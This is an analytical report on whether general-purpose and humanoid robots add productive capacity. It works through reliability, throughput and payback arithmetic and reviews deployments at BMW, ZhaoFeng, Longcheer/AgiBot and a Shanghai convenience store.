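# General-purpose robots and the growth of physical production

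## What a robot must achieve to add productive capacity

A general-purpose robot can take on a new physical task mainly through new software or training, without a redesign of the robot or its workplace. Many of the robots companies now sell as general-purpose are humanoids, with a roughly human upper body and two arms, on legs or wheels. Firms in China and the United States build them mostly for factories and warehouses. Chinese shipments may rise from about 18,000 units in 2025 to 62,500 in 2026, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*.

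Besides saving wages, general-purpose robots might raise productive capacity, the most that a factory, industry or economy can produce in a year with its existing equipment and workers. A firm can buy more equipment, but the equipment needs operators, who can't be manufactured the way equipment can. If robots could do the operators' work in mining, logistics, manufacturing and construction, capacity could rise without more people. Part of the extra output could then be capital goods, which are used to make other goods and include machines, robots, data centre chips, power plants and factory buildings. Robots would then be helping to produce more robots and the chips, power and factories that robots need. Forecasts of very fast industrial growth rely on this feedback loop. Whether it can start depends on quantities such as how many good parts a robot makes in an hour and how often someone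 has to restart it.

### Programmed arms, single-purpose machines and general-purpose robots

The ordinary industrial robot is an arm. ISO, the international standards body, defines it as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with at least three programmable axes, and IFR, the robot industry's international federation, uses that definition in its statistics. Under this definition, an arm counts as multipurpose even if it must be physically altered for a different application. IEEE's *Industrial robots* adds that the definition excludes the gripper and the fixtures that hold the part. The arm is very hard to outperform at a fixed job, with cycle times (the time to finish one unit of a repeated task) as short as 10 seconds, according to City News Service. But engineers have had to program its every motion in advance, at great expense, and small manufacturers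 that frequently switch processes still load their machines by hand.

A driverless mining truck is a different sort of machine. It senses its surroundings and picks its own path, so nobody scripts its movements, yet its body fits one job. Autonomy therefore doesn't make a machine general, and generality doesn't require autonomy either: a manipulator that a person steers from a distance can do a huge range of tasks. (ISO's draft vocabulary classes that manipulator as a "robotic device" and not as a robot.)

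General-purpose robots differ from earlier robots mostly in their control software. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a single model that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's motions. To teach a new task, people typically steer the robot through it many times, and developers train the model further on the recordings. The cost of switching a robot to a new job therefore shifts from mechanical engineering to data collection.

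Robots at work today often fall short of the definition, even when they are general in shape. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* reports that engineers design many current robots to do one job in a clearly defined space. Digit, the humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, carries warehouse totes, for example. The Chinese maker UBTech needs people to swap its robots' hands between tasks, according to VnExpress' *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans*.

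### What a demonstration video leaves out

A video shows that a robot finished a task at least once, but it rarely gives the success rate. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) complain in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* that many research papers report this rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or what counted as success.

Speed is the next omission. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a benchmark for factory-style tasks, distinguishes a robot's opportunities per hour from its good-part throughput. If a part arrives every τ seconds, the robot gets 3600/τ opportunities an hour, so a 5-second interval gives 720. Good-part throughput is 3600 times the number of successes, divided by the seconds observed, including time lost to misses and stoppages. The output ratio is the acceptable work a robot completes in an hour divided by what a trained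 person completes in an hour at the same task.

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for robots, such as opening doors and peeling an orange. Within four months, the startup Physical Intelligence announced that its robot had done ten of them. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reports that the robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of these tasks and succeeded 52% of the time. If failed attempts last as long as successful ones, the ratio of its output to a person's is between about 0.05 and 0.13.

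Another factor is how often a person must intervene to correct, restart or remotely steer the robot. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a 2024 event, almost certainly under remote control, according to Understanding AI. A robot that needs a full-time remote operator only shifts the labour to that operator.

A robot's output also depends on how long it can work. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* puts most humanoids' battery life at two to four hours, compared with shifts of eight to twelve hours. Heat can be a tighter limit. One analyst estimates in Understanding AI that operators of Unitree's G1, a small and popular humanoid, get five to 15 minutes of work from it before it needs ten minutes of rest.

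Price lists leave out the cost of installing a robot. Historically, a robot's sticker price has been "well under half" of what it costs to deploy, according to Understanding AI. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of the research literature, lists high system cost and the lack of common integration standards among the barriers to adoption.

The last omission, transfer, bears most directly on whether a robot is general-purpose. Transfer is how well a robot trained in one setting performs a new task or works in a new place, and how much extra work that takes. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best broad measurement so far, with 5,699 paired comparisons run at 124 sites such as homes, offices and food courts in September and October 2026. Without task-specific training, no model succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category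 of task. The team also gave five models the same 100 demonstrations for each of 20 tasks and tested each model 25 times per task. Success then varied unpredictably, from 0 to 100%. On the same arm, one model opened a drawer every time but never put a marker in its holder, while another never opened the drawer but placed the marker 88% of the time. The best model on a two-armed robot averaged 93.6% over five tasks, but no model completed any task on a walking humanoid.

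Those demonstrations came from the same robot in the same place as the test, which makes transfer easier. However, the startup Generalist announced in August 2026 that its latest model could learn a new task from a single human demonstration, and its competitor Skild AI soon made a similar claim. Both claims come from company announcements rather than records of robots in regular use.

A robot's throughput can fall sharply between company tests and a working site. Parcel-sorting robots from the Chinese maker Robotera handled about 600 parcels an hour in the company's own tests, but about 100 an hour at a China Post centre in Shenzhen, where the light was poor and the parcels varied in shape. Huxiu's *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026) reports that the rate rose to about 900 an hour in March 2026 and 1,200 by the end of May, level with a skilled worker. Engineers had been on site since November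 2025, and nobody has published what their time cost.

### Why 99% is a poor success rate

At a station that handles 300 units an hour, a robot with a 99% success rate fails three times an hour. At 99.9% it fails once every three hours and twenty minutes, and at 99.99% about once every 33 hours, or roughly four working shifts.

Suppose each failure takes a person two minutes to clear, and the robot stands still meanwhile. At 99% it loses six minutes in every hour, a tenth of its output. A hundred such robots would produce 300 failures an hour, which is full-time work for ten people. At 99.99% the same hundred robots would need six minutes of attention an hour between them. So the move from 99% to 99.99%, which looks like a rounding error, decides whether one person can look after ten robots or about a thousand. (A robot that notices a missed grasp and tries again costs seconds and needs no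 intervention, so recovery can matter as much as the raw rate.)

A robot is less likely to complete a longer job, because each step is another chance to fail. If each step is 99% reliable, a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time and a hundred-step task about 37% of the time.

Small trials can't show that a robot is reliable enough for production. After 25 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Demonstrating 99.99% reliability takes about 30,000 consecutive successes, or 100 hours of faultless work at 300 units an hour. Only long service produces that kind of evidence. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* acknowledges that academic benchmarks for generalist robots mostly test performance in unfamiliar conditions rather than repeatability, speed or safety.

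### Payback time, worked twice

Payback time is how long a robot takes to save as much as it cost to buy, install and adapt. In weeks:

payback time = installed cost / (output ratio × hours a week × hourly labour cost − weekly supervision cost)

The most optimistic well-known case is in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* by Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. He imagines a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labour and pays for itself in six weeks. The table compares this with a less favourable case, and every input in both columns is an assumption.

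| | Binder's robot | Slower robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Installed cost (assumed) | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| Labour cost per hour (assumed) | $30 | $30 |
| Output ratio (assumed) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Hours a week (assumed) | 168 | 80 |
| Supervision per week (assumed) | $0 | $320 |
| Saving per week (calculated) | $5,040 | $640 |
| Payback time (calculated) | about 6 weeks | about 234 weeks, or 4.5 years |

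The two results differ by a factor of 39, and no single pessimistic assumption explains the gap. Price accounts for a factor of 5, the output ratio for 2.5, hours for 2.1 and supervision for 1.5.

Binder's figure assumes AI that can do the cognitive work people do, and he says current systems are not close to it. With such AI, payback would stay short even if the robot cost much more. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, guesses that the computing for a capable robot might at first cost as much as $10 an hour. Adding that $10 an hour to the cost of Binder's robot lengthens payback to nine weeks, and doubling the installed cost as well lengthens it to 18. The result depends mainly on the assumption that the robot has an unsupervised output ratio of 1.

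The slower robot is closer to what makers report in 2026. UBTech's brand manager said its humanoids reach 30 to 50% of human productivity, and only in certain tasks (The Irish Times, *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer*, 2026). A maker of garment-factory humanoids put the figure at 20 to 30% (潮新闻, *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？*, 2026), and loading times at a Chinese bearing plant also imply a ratio near 0.4. The price is plausible too. McKinsey puts prototypes at $150,000 to $500,000 and says humanoids must fall to $20,000 to $50,000 to compete with people, while JPMorgan estimates about $120,000 for a robot ready for supply-chain work, as reported in The Daily Upside's *Humanoid Robots Can Outrun Usain Bolt, But Complex Tasks Are Taking Longer*. Eighty hours is two eight-hour shifts, five days a week. The $320 pays for between ten and eleven hours of a $30-an-hour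 person's attention.

At an output ratio of 0.8, the slower robot would pay back in under two years. At 0.2 it would take 18 years, and below about 0.13 it would never cover the cost of its supervisor. The example could also easily understate the robot's cost. The Robot Report, drawing on Agility's securities filing, lists Digit's purchase terms as about $200,000 for the robot, $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. That yearly charge is $692 a week, more than the slower robot's entire weekly saving.

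Agility advertises a payback of about 1.1 years. In Huxiu's reconstruction, the calculation assumes that Digit works 120 hours a week and replaces $30.50 of labour each hour, and it counts only the $200,000 against that saving. Adding the deployment fee and the yearly charge lengthens the payback to 1.4 years. Also cutting the output ratio to 0.4 lengthens it to about five and a half years, which exceeds the five years of service Agility assumes, though the 5% annual wage rises Agility also assumes would shorten it to about 4.6. The 120 hours are a projection, and the workday of more than 20 hours behind such schedules is a target, according to *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026).

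As of September 2026, Huxiu found no company that had published price, hours, interventions and savings for the same real project. The newer industry metrics don't supply all of this information either. In October, AgiBot, a Chinese humanoid robot maker, proposed multiplying the number of active robots by their autonomous hours and by an output ratio, according to PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*. This would be better than counting shipments, but it doesn't include costs.

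### One job automated, one industry enlarged, or growth that compounds

A short payback time means that a robot is worth buying, but it doesn't show that the robot adds productive capacity. If a robot takes over loading at one station of a line whose speed is limited by a different station, the plant makes as many parts as before with a smaller wage bill. The worker may go on to produce something elsewhere, but that needs separate evidence.

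A robot raises output when it relieves whatever was limiting production. For example, if a plant can hire only enough workers for two eight-hour shifts, robots that run a third shift raise its output by half with the same machinery. This gain in capacity happens only once, because the plant then runs around the clock and its output stops growing unless someone builds more plant.

Growth compounds only if enough output goes back into capital goods each year to more than replace those that wear out. Binder estimates that the United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and that most of the investment replaces worn-out equipment, so little output now adds capacity. At a steady growth rate, the doubling time is about 0.69 divided by the yearly rate, so capacity that grows 10% a year doubles in about seven years.

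Payback time gives a first idea of how fast robots could finance more robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a $100,000 humanoid working nearly nonstop could earn enough in six months to double the robot stock, if its owners reinvested everything. If the slower robot lasts five years, it saves $166,400, enough to buy its replacement and about a ninth of another robot. With every dollar reinvested, the robot stock would grow about 2% a year.

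People can buy robots only if factories can make them. Closure is the share of its own parts, materials and labour that a production system can supply for itself. A robot plant that makes frames and motors but buys bearings and chips can't keep doubling unless its suppliers double too. Binder and others use input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other industry, to compute the von Neumann growth rate. This is the fastest steady rate at which an economy could grow if it reinvested all its net output. They calculate that a fully automated economy could double roughly every year, assuming capable robots exist. Growth depends as much on what the output is used for as on how much there is. A robot loading gears for robot joints adds to the next round of production, but the same robot, at the same output ratio, adds nothing to it when loading panels for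 family cars.

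## Humanoid robots loading parts at BMW and in a Chinese bearing plant

In 2025 two humanoid robots loaded metal panels for family cars at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. BMW and the robots' maker, the California company Figure AI, published accounts of the trial. For about a year, ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel hub bearings, has used about 15 humanoids from Leju Robotics to load parts. The robots in both plants have done production work, but nobody has shown that they saved either company money.

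### Six months of daily work at Spartanburg

The Spartanburg robots were Figure 02s, the second humanoid model made by Figure. BMW Group says it had already tested the model on the same kind of task for several weeks in 2024.

Normally a worker takes sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and sets them on a welding fixture, a frame that holds them in position. Industrial arms then weld the parts and feed them into the main line. Figure 02 took over the loading. In each cycle it had to place three parts to within 5 millimetres in about two seconds, according to Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*.

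Figure had three targets for the robot. Each cycle had to take 84 seconds, including 37 seconds of loading. The robot had to place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of each shift's cycles, and nobody should have to pause or reset it during a shift. Figure published these targets without the results.

Its published totals agree with those in BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026). The robots ran for about 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and helped to build more than 30,000 X3s. That works out at 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds. At three parts a cycle, the average cycle took 150 seconds rather than 84.

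The robots were not necessarily slow. The totals come to one load per car and 24 cars an hour. If the welding station needed parts for only 24 cars an hour, a person would have loaded no more than the robots did. If it was always ready for more, the robots worked at about 56% of the required pace. Neither company has published how often the robots had to wait.

The averages show how demanding the reliability targets were. A ten-hour shift at 24 cycles an hour has 240 cycles, so a 99% success rate still allows two misloaded fixtures a day. To meet the target of zero interventions as well, the robot would have to correct its own mistakes, or someone would have to fix the fixture without stopping the robot.

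The robots were at the plant for ten months according to BMW and eleven according to Figure, but did about six months of daily production work. Neither company gives start and end dates. The eleven months seem to include testing before full operation. Figure delivered robots to the plant within six months of first bringing up the model and started running them every working day within ten, which leaves about four months for tests. It also mentions "six months of daily runtime". The total of 1,250 hours fits this, since it equals 125 ten-hour shifts, or 25 five-day weeks. Ten months on that schedule would have come to more than 2,100 hours.

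A car body at Spartanburg starts as about 400 pieces of steel, according to BMW Group, and the humanoid robots placed three of them. More than 2,000 conventional robots and 1,000 people work in the body shop and turn out 1,450 bodies a day. At that rate, the 30,000 cars are about three weeks of production.

BMW had to adapt the plant slightly, adding safety barriers and partitions and improving the hall's 5G coverage. BMWBLOG's *Inside BMW's Humanoid Robot Reveal* (2026) also lists Wi-Fi 6 and standardised interfaces among the prerequisites. BMW Group said in February 2026 that it chose the body shop because the shop was already highly automated, its staff were used to new technology and driverless carts already brought most of the material. The company says the move from laboratory to production went faster than it expected. The move might be slower in a plant without those advantages.

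Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" but gives no count. The forearm failed most often. It has three degrees of freedom in a tight space that is hard to cool, and in the Figure 02 robot, a separate circuit board relayed signals from the main computer to the wrist motors. Figure removed that board and the moving cables in its next model, Figure 03.

Neither company has said how fast a person loads the same fixture, how often people intervened, whether interventions became rarer, or what the robots and engineers cost. Figure says it logged every intervention.

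### New robots and new tasks in 2026

After the trial, Figure retired its Figure 02 robots, including those at BMW. Its newer model, Figure 03, went to Spartanburg in 2026 to do a different job, which BMW announced in Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*. The robot picks unsorted parts out of large containers and places them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them, a common task that carmakers call sequencing. An automated vehicle then takes the trolley to the line.

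Sequencing is harder than loading a fixture because the parts can shift or block one another from view in the container, and the robot also has to pull a heavy cart. But Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* describes the work as a "first demonstration" and gives no figures for rate, hours or success. The robots run for four to five hours on a charge, so two again take turns, according to Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*. BMW told the magazine that it was validating the application and had no target number of robots to announce.

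In August, Ulrich Wieland, who runs logistics at the plant, told the New York Times that the robots were "still slower than humans" but that development was moving quickly (Carscoops, *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*). BMW has not said how much slower the robots are.

We can learn little about transfer from the change of task, because the robot changed too. Figure 03 has tactile sensors and cameras in its hands, and it runs on newer control software. Neither company has said how much data or engineering time the new task took, or announced that a Figure 03 took over the old loading job.

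According to BMW's announcements, the robot it is testing at its plant in Leipzig, Germany, is AEON, a humanoid on wheels from the Zurich company Hexagon Robotics. The Czech site volny.centrum.cz instead named Figure 02. Hexagon confirmed in June, in *New milestone with BMW Group* (2026), that AEON had begun production tasks there while still in training.

AEON first worked at Leipzig in December 2025, and BMW planned more tests for April 2026 before the pilot itself in the summer. BMW plans to use two robots, each for a different application, and wants both in production by the end of the year. The work includes making components and assembling high-voltage batteries, which people do in cumbersome protective clothing. AEON also carries a scanner around car bodies to look for defects. The news agency dpa-AFX watched it do this for *Unermüdliche Kollegen* (2026) and reported that the robot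 still seemed rather cautious. BMW kept the robots in separate areas for safety, according to Abendzeitung's *Maschine statt Mensch?*.

Hexagon Robotics' president, Arnaud Robert, says that about 20 demonstrations, with a person steering the robot, are enough for AEON to work autonomously. BMW's robotics centre in Munich recorded about 2,000 demonstrations for a single task, picking parts from a bin, and then trained the model overnight. Even that may save time, since a BMW engineer told BMWBLOG that conventional automation would have taken a lot longer than a week. The difference in the number of demonstrations could come from the difficulty of the task or the success rate each company wanted, but neither has published a success rate.

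BMW also hopes to bring in-house some of the production it now buys from suppliers. Michael Ströbel, its head of process management, says humanoids could make this possible, according to BMWBLOG's *BMW Deploys Humanoid Robots in Europe for the First Time* (2026). Doing so would raise BMW's output, but it would raise the economy's output only if the suppliers then used their workers and machines to make something else.

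### Fifteen robots at ZhaoFeng

ZhaoFeng's figures include a success rate and a comparison with human workers, which BMW's do not. Its 15 Kuavo robots, each at its own workstation, load and unload more than ten types of parts with inner diameters of 80 to 120 millimetres. City News Service reports about 1,000 hours of running time over a year, more than 60,000 parts and a success rate above 98%. A loading cycle takes a robot 35 to 40 seconds and a skilled worker about 15, so a robot's output while running is about 0.4 times the worker's.

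The robots couldn't hold the parts steadily when they first arrived. Leju and ZhaoFeng put them through about 15,000 grasping attempts, or one for every four parts they later handled in production, adjusting the grip force and software as they went. The robots could already succeed more than 95% of the time in a laboratory, but the production line had oil stains, changing light and people walking past, so the team had to keep adding data from the line to keep the success rate at 98%.

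The 1,000 hours are probably the total for all 15 robots. If each robot had run for 1,000 hours, it would have handled only four parts an hour, which is far too slow for a 40-second cycle. A total of 1,000 hours gives 60 parts an hour per robot, about two-thirds of what the cycle time allows. The average robot would then have run for about 67 hours in the year, or roughly eight working days.

At 15 seconds a part, one skilled worker could load 60,000 parts in 250 hours, a little over six working weeks. The worker would also have to wait for machines and take breaks, so the 15 robots produced in a year roughly what one person could produce in two or three months.

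The 98% success rate would become a problem if ZhaoFeng ran the robots all day. Fifteen robots at full speed would together make about 30 errors an hour. If a person took two minutes to clear each one, the fleet would need one full-time attendant while doing the loading of about six people. City News Service doesn't report how many errors the robots fix themselves.

| | Figure 02, Spartanburg | Kuavo, ZhaoFeng |
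| --- | --- | --- |
| Robots | 2, taking turns | 15 |
| Running time | about 1,250 hours | about 1,000 hours |
| Parts loaded | over 90,000 | over 60,000 |
| Parts per running hour (calculated) | 72 | 60 |
| Success rate | target above 99%, result unpublished | above 98% |
| Cycle time | target 84 seconds for three parts | 35–40 seconds |
| Skilled worker's cycle time | unpublished | about 15 seconds |
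| Interventions | target zero, result unpublished | unpublished |
| Installed cost | unpublished | unpublished |

### Why a factory would choose the slower machine

ZhaoFeng's humanoids are slower than a fixed arm, which has a 10-second cycle. But a fixed arm can't simply carry on after a tool change, so at plants that often switch products, humanoids mainly compete with human workers. City News Service reports that factories are training humanoids partly because they expect labour shortages and partly to collect scarce data from real production lines.

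The humanoid's flexibility helps most with small batches. The arm is about 27 seconds faster on each part. If we assume that refitting and reprogramming the arm for a new part stops the station for eight hours longer than teaching the humanoid does, the arm needs a batch of about 1,050 parts to catch up. But the humanoid would lose this advantage if every new part took thousands of practice grasps. It can handle ZhaoFeng's ten-odd part types partly because they resemble one another.

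A person is better than either machine at small batches, taking 15 seconds a part with almost no changeover. So the humanoid makes sense only if workers are scarce or expensive enough to offset its lower speed.

Car body shops are different because they make long runs of similar parts and robot arms already do most of the work. BMW's Munich body shop is 98% automated, according to Industriemagazin's *Humanoide Roboter*, and at Spartanburg machines do 99% of the welding. The jobs left to people are mostly ones that arms do badly, such as taking parts out of a bin. Figure claims that fixed automation can't do the sequencing job at all. But Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told the New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs for less.

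Carmakers also disagree about how humanlike the robot should be. General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands, but its product chief, Sterling Anderson, says it isn't clear that legs are useful in a factory. Figure 02 took about 1.2 million steps at Spartanburg, or 40 for each load, and wheels could presumably have covered that distance on a flat factory floor. Hexagon tested several ways of moving and chose wheels for AEON because they were faster and used less energy.

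Other carmakers' plans also suggest that humanoids can't yet keep up on the line. Mercedes is testing humanoids from the American company Apptronik to sort and handle components, and Hyundai wants its robots to organise parts for human assemblers. A slow robot can prepare a trolley of parts without holding up the line, but fitting parts to moving cars means keeping pace with it. BMW's assembly lines finish a car every 55 to 56 seconds, and workers climb into the cars as they move to fit parts. BMW told reporters that it didn't expect to see a robot do that in the near future.

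Renault, which runs 11,000 conventional robots, says human dexterity and quick decisions remain irreplaceable, according to volny.centrum.cz. But it plans to have ten humanoids working by the end of 2026 and 350 a year later.

### From "it worked" to "it pays"

Brett Adcock, Figure's founder, said the Spartanburg deployment proved that humanoids can be "a valuable asset". The deployment is good evidence that a humanoid can work in a car plant for months. If the robots had fully replaced a worker who costs $30 an hour for all 1,250 hours, without supervision, they would have saved $37,500 in labor costs.

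Neither company has published the price of a Figure 02. Robert puts AEON's price in the six figures, so this paragraph uses $100,000, the bottom of that range, as an estimate for a Figure 02. The loading station needed two robots because one charged while the other worked, so the pair would cost $200,000 before installation. The trial would have recovered less than a fifth of that.

Running the same robots longer, for 50 hours a week all year, would save $78,000 a year and recover their cost in about 2.6 years, or about 4.6 years if they really worked at 56% of a person's pace. The cost of any supervision, maintenance or barriers would lengthen both periods. But Figure withdrew the robots after less than a year at the plant because it had a better model. A buyer who expects robots to improve and go out of date this quickly can't spread their cost over five years.

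The main objection to this calculation is that BMW ran the trial to learn, not to save money, and what it learned may make later robots cheaper to install. Ströbel says that once BMW has taught one robot a task, all of them can do it, so the teaching cost per robot falls as the fleet grows. I find this plausible for identical robots at identical stations.

BMW's two robots at Leipzig do different jobs, and Figure 03 does a third at Spartanburg, so BMW isn't yet spreading the cost of teaching one job over many robots.

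Forecasts of quick payback depend on robots getting cheaper. In a study cited by volny.centrum.cz, the consultancy NEXERY estimates that a humanoid system costs 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech crowns today, very roughly $100,000 to $230,000. It expects the cost to fall to about 1.3 million crowns by the end of the decade, and payback to take less than a year in labour-intensive plants. Economic viability is one of BMW's five criteria for judging such projects, but the company hasn't published how either robot scored.

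A robot could also be worth buying for extra output rather than saved wages. ZhaoFeng is exploring whether robots could calibrate positions on a line of 26 to 28 workstations while the line is closed, which could add two to three hours of production a day. On a line that runs 16 hours a day, that would raise output by 13 to 19%. The robots could work slowly because nobody would be waiting for them.

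## Robots moved to new tasks and places: a tablet line, a shop and 30 homes

The robots at BMW and ZhaoFeng each learned one kind of job at a time. AgiBot has tried its G2 robot on more varied work, including testing tablets, machining seat-belt parts and serving in a shop. The G2 has a humanlike upper body on a wheeled base, with seven joints in each arm and a waist that bends and twists, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026). Its body stays the same from job to job, so its record gives some idea of how much it takes to teach a robot new work. Most of the figures come from AgiBot or its customers.

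### Testing tablets in Nanchang

Longcheer, which makes devices for brands such as Xiaomi, Samsung and Lenovo, has a tablet factory in Nanchang, in eastern China. People still do the earlier stages of production, and G2s work on the final tests. A robot takes a tablet off the conveyor, puts it in a test machine, and later sorts the good tablets from the faulty ones, which people collect.

A Longcheer manager explained the method to the Chinese business news site 每经网 in *从跳舞打拳到进厂干活* (2026). A camera near the gripper reads one QR code on the conveyor to find the tablet and another on the test machine to find where it goes. The camera's resolution is only about 640 by 860 pixels, so it gives a rough position, and force sensors guide the rest of the movement. If the tablet doesn't sit properly, the robot lifts it and tries again. Engineers trained this last step with reinforcement learning, in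 which software learns through practice to repeat whatever scores well.

The QR codes mean that Longcheer did adapt the workplace, though a printed label costs far less than a custom fixture.

In April AgiBot (2026) claimed up to 310 units an hour, 19 to 20 seconds per operation and a success rate above 99%. It also livestreamed an eight-hour shift with 2,283 tasks and no errors. At least two robots must have shared the work, because a robot that needs 19 seconds per operation can do only about 1,500 in eight hours. According to the journalist Yi Ling, the camera followed a single robot, which may explain why CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) credits the total to one. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported that four robots worked the shift. Four robots would have been busy less than 40% of the time, perhaps because the conveyor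 or the test machines set the pace.

A longer livestream in June had eight robots and ran for six days. AgiBot reported 64,828 tasks in about 64 hours, with a 99.99% success rate. The line produced 17,625 tablets, or about 275 an hour, and each went through roughly four tests. If a task means handling one tablet at one test, that would be about 70,500 tasks, close to the number AgiBot reported.

The eight robots together did about 1,000 tasks an hour, or 127 each. Each robot therefore averaged one task every 28 seconds, compared with the claimed 18 to 20 seconds. So the robots were either slower than claimed or idle about a third of the time.

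The robots worked from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m., the factory's normal schedule, according to Zhang's *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* (2026). Six days of 11 hours come to 66 hours, which fits AgiBot's total. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) wrongly describes the run as continuous, 24 hours a day.

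A success rate of 99.99% over 64,828 tasks implies between four and nine failures. Early in the run, one robot lost communication with a test machine and two tablets ended up stacked together, so someone had to separate them. The robot reported the fault, moved to another station and was working again about two minutes later. The success rate briefly fell to about 99.96%, equivalent to one failure in 2,500 tasks.

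This is much stronger evidence of reliability than ZhaoFeng's 98%, and the sample is big enough to support the claim. But AgiBot counted the successes itself and hasn't said whether they include tablets that the robot had to lift and place again. Gasgoo notes that the public material also omits how many engineers the robots needed.

The robots started on a secondary line in December 2025 and joined the main line in March. Zhang reports that a joint team from the two companies found and fixed about 60 problems between December and the livestream. Some were sensor errors that made robots collide, and others were mismatched communication protocols that lost commands.

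In April, AgiBot planned to have 100 robots at Longcheer by the third quarter of 2026. In July, a Longcheer manager repeated that target and spoke of eventually using nearly 1,000, according to the technology outlet Leitech (2026). Neither company seems to have announced that the 100 arrived. In late November, Gasgoo still mentioned only eight robots in its account of the project.

### Does the tablet job pay?

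Leitech reports AgiBot's estimate that the G2 works at 80 to 90% of a person's speed on the tablet line, about twice the ratio at ZhaoFeng. In June the robots worked only the day shift, so each did slightly less than one person's work. By Worken, a measure AgiBot proposed in October, the June run comes to about 435 hours of human work, or 40 shifts of 11 hours. Eight robots therefore did the work of between six and seven people.

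Published estimates of savings conflict. *智元官宣新品,加速具身智能商业化* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 环球网 on AgiBot's partner conference in April, gives the G2's payback time at Longcheer as two years. Leitech says that in electronics factories generally, a humanoid replacing two workers saves about 140,000 yuan (roughly $20,000) a year in wages but costs 180,000 yuan a year in depreciation and maintenance, so the factory would lose 40,000 yuan a year on each robot.

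Leitech's figures imply that a worker costs 70,000 yuan a year. A robot working one shift at 85% of a person's speed would save about 60,000 yuan a year. To pay for itself in two years, the robot would have to cost less than 120,000 yuan, including installation and two years of maintenance and supervision. Working two shifts would double that limit to about 240,000 yuan. AgiBot hasn't published what Longcheer pays.

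Longcheer already uses many ordinary robot arms to test phones and tablets, so it didn't need the G2 to automate testing. The manager told 每经网 that the difference is mobility. When orders fall, the factory can move a G2 to another job, while an arm has to stay where it is. Engineers can train the G2 away from the line and send the new software to every robot. The financial case for the G2 therefore depends on how cheaply it can change jobs.

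### Seat belts, speakers and a convenience store

By the end of 2025, the G2 was tapping holes in aluminium seat-belt parts at a plant of Joyson, a car-parts maker. A worker took about 18 seconds per cycle. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that the robot took as little as 12.9 seconds and raised efficiency by about a third. Gasgoo gives the robot's average as 15.28 seconds, which raises hourly output by about 18% if it runs without stopping. The success rate was about 99%, so roughly two cycles an hour failed.

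This is a rare case of a humanoid working faster than the person it replaced.

In late November AgiBot announced a second job for the G2 at Longcheer, fitting speaker units into devices. *智元精灵G2在龙旗科技产线承担喇叭BOX安装任务并实现并线生产* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, reports that the same robot can do both jobs without custom modification. Fitting a speaker is harder than loading a tester, because the part has to go into exactly the right place inside the product. *Robot hình người AgiBot G2 "đứng dây chuyền" ráp loa* (2026), from the Vietnamese site Kiến Thức, rightly notes that June's 99.99% doesn't measure performance on the new task. AgiBot didn't give a speed or success rate for the new task or say how long the training took.

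A shop is a bigger change than a new station in the same factory. In early November AgiBot put six G2s to work for 24 hours in a convenience store in Shanghai's Xuhui district. The shift covered the lunch rush, the evening, the night and breakfast. The robots completed 1,730 tasks, according to NDTV (2026):

| Task | Number completed |
| --- | --- |
| Greeting customers | 683 |
| Fetching and handing over items | 369 |
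| Checking and restocking shelves | 277 |
| Making coffee | 147 |
| Cleaning tables | 128 |
| Serving hot food | 126 |

Greetings make up 39% of the tasks and need almost no physical skill. The other 1,047 tasks come to about seven per robot per hour. Low demand may explain some of this slow pace, since a shop has few customers at 4 a.m. Without a count of customers or a human crew on the same shift, we can't calculate the ratio of robot to human output.

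Four of the robots did well enough, and two failed. When the cleaning robot came across a full rubbish bin on its route, it left the store instead of dealing with the bin and didn't come back. The robot that checked and restocked the shelves was too slow to keep up with sales and, according to the assessment, also lacked initiative.

The two failures need different remedies. A slow robot can be useful if it works during quiet hours or the shop buys a second one. But a robot that walks out when it meets a full bin needs someone nearby, and full bins aren't rare in a shop. The engineers on the Nanchang line could work through a list of 60 problems because the same conveyor feeds the same testers all day, but in a shop new problems keep coming up.

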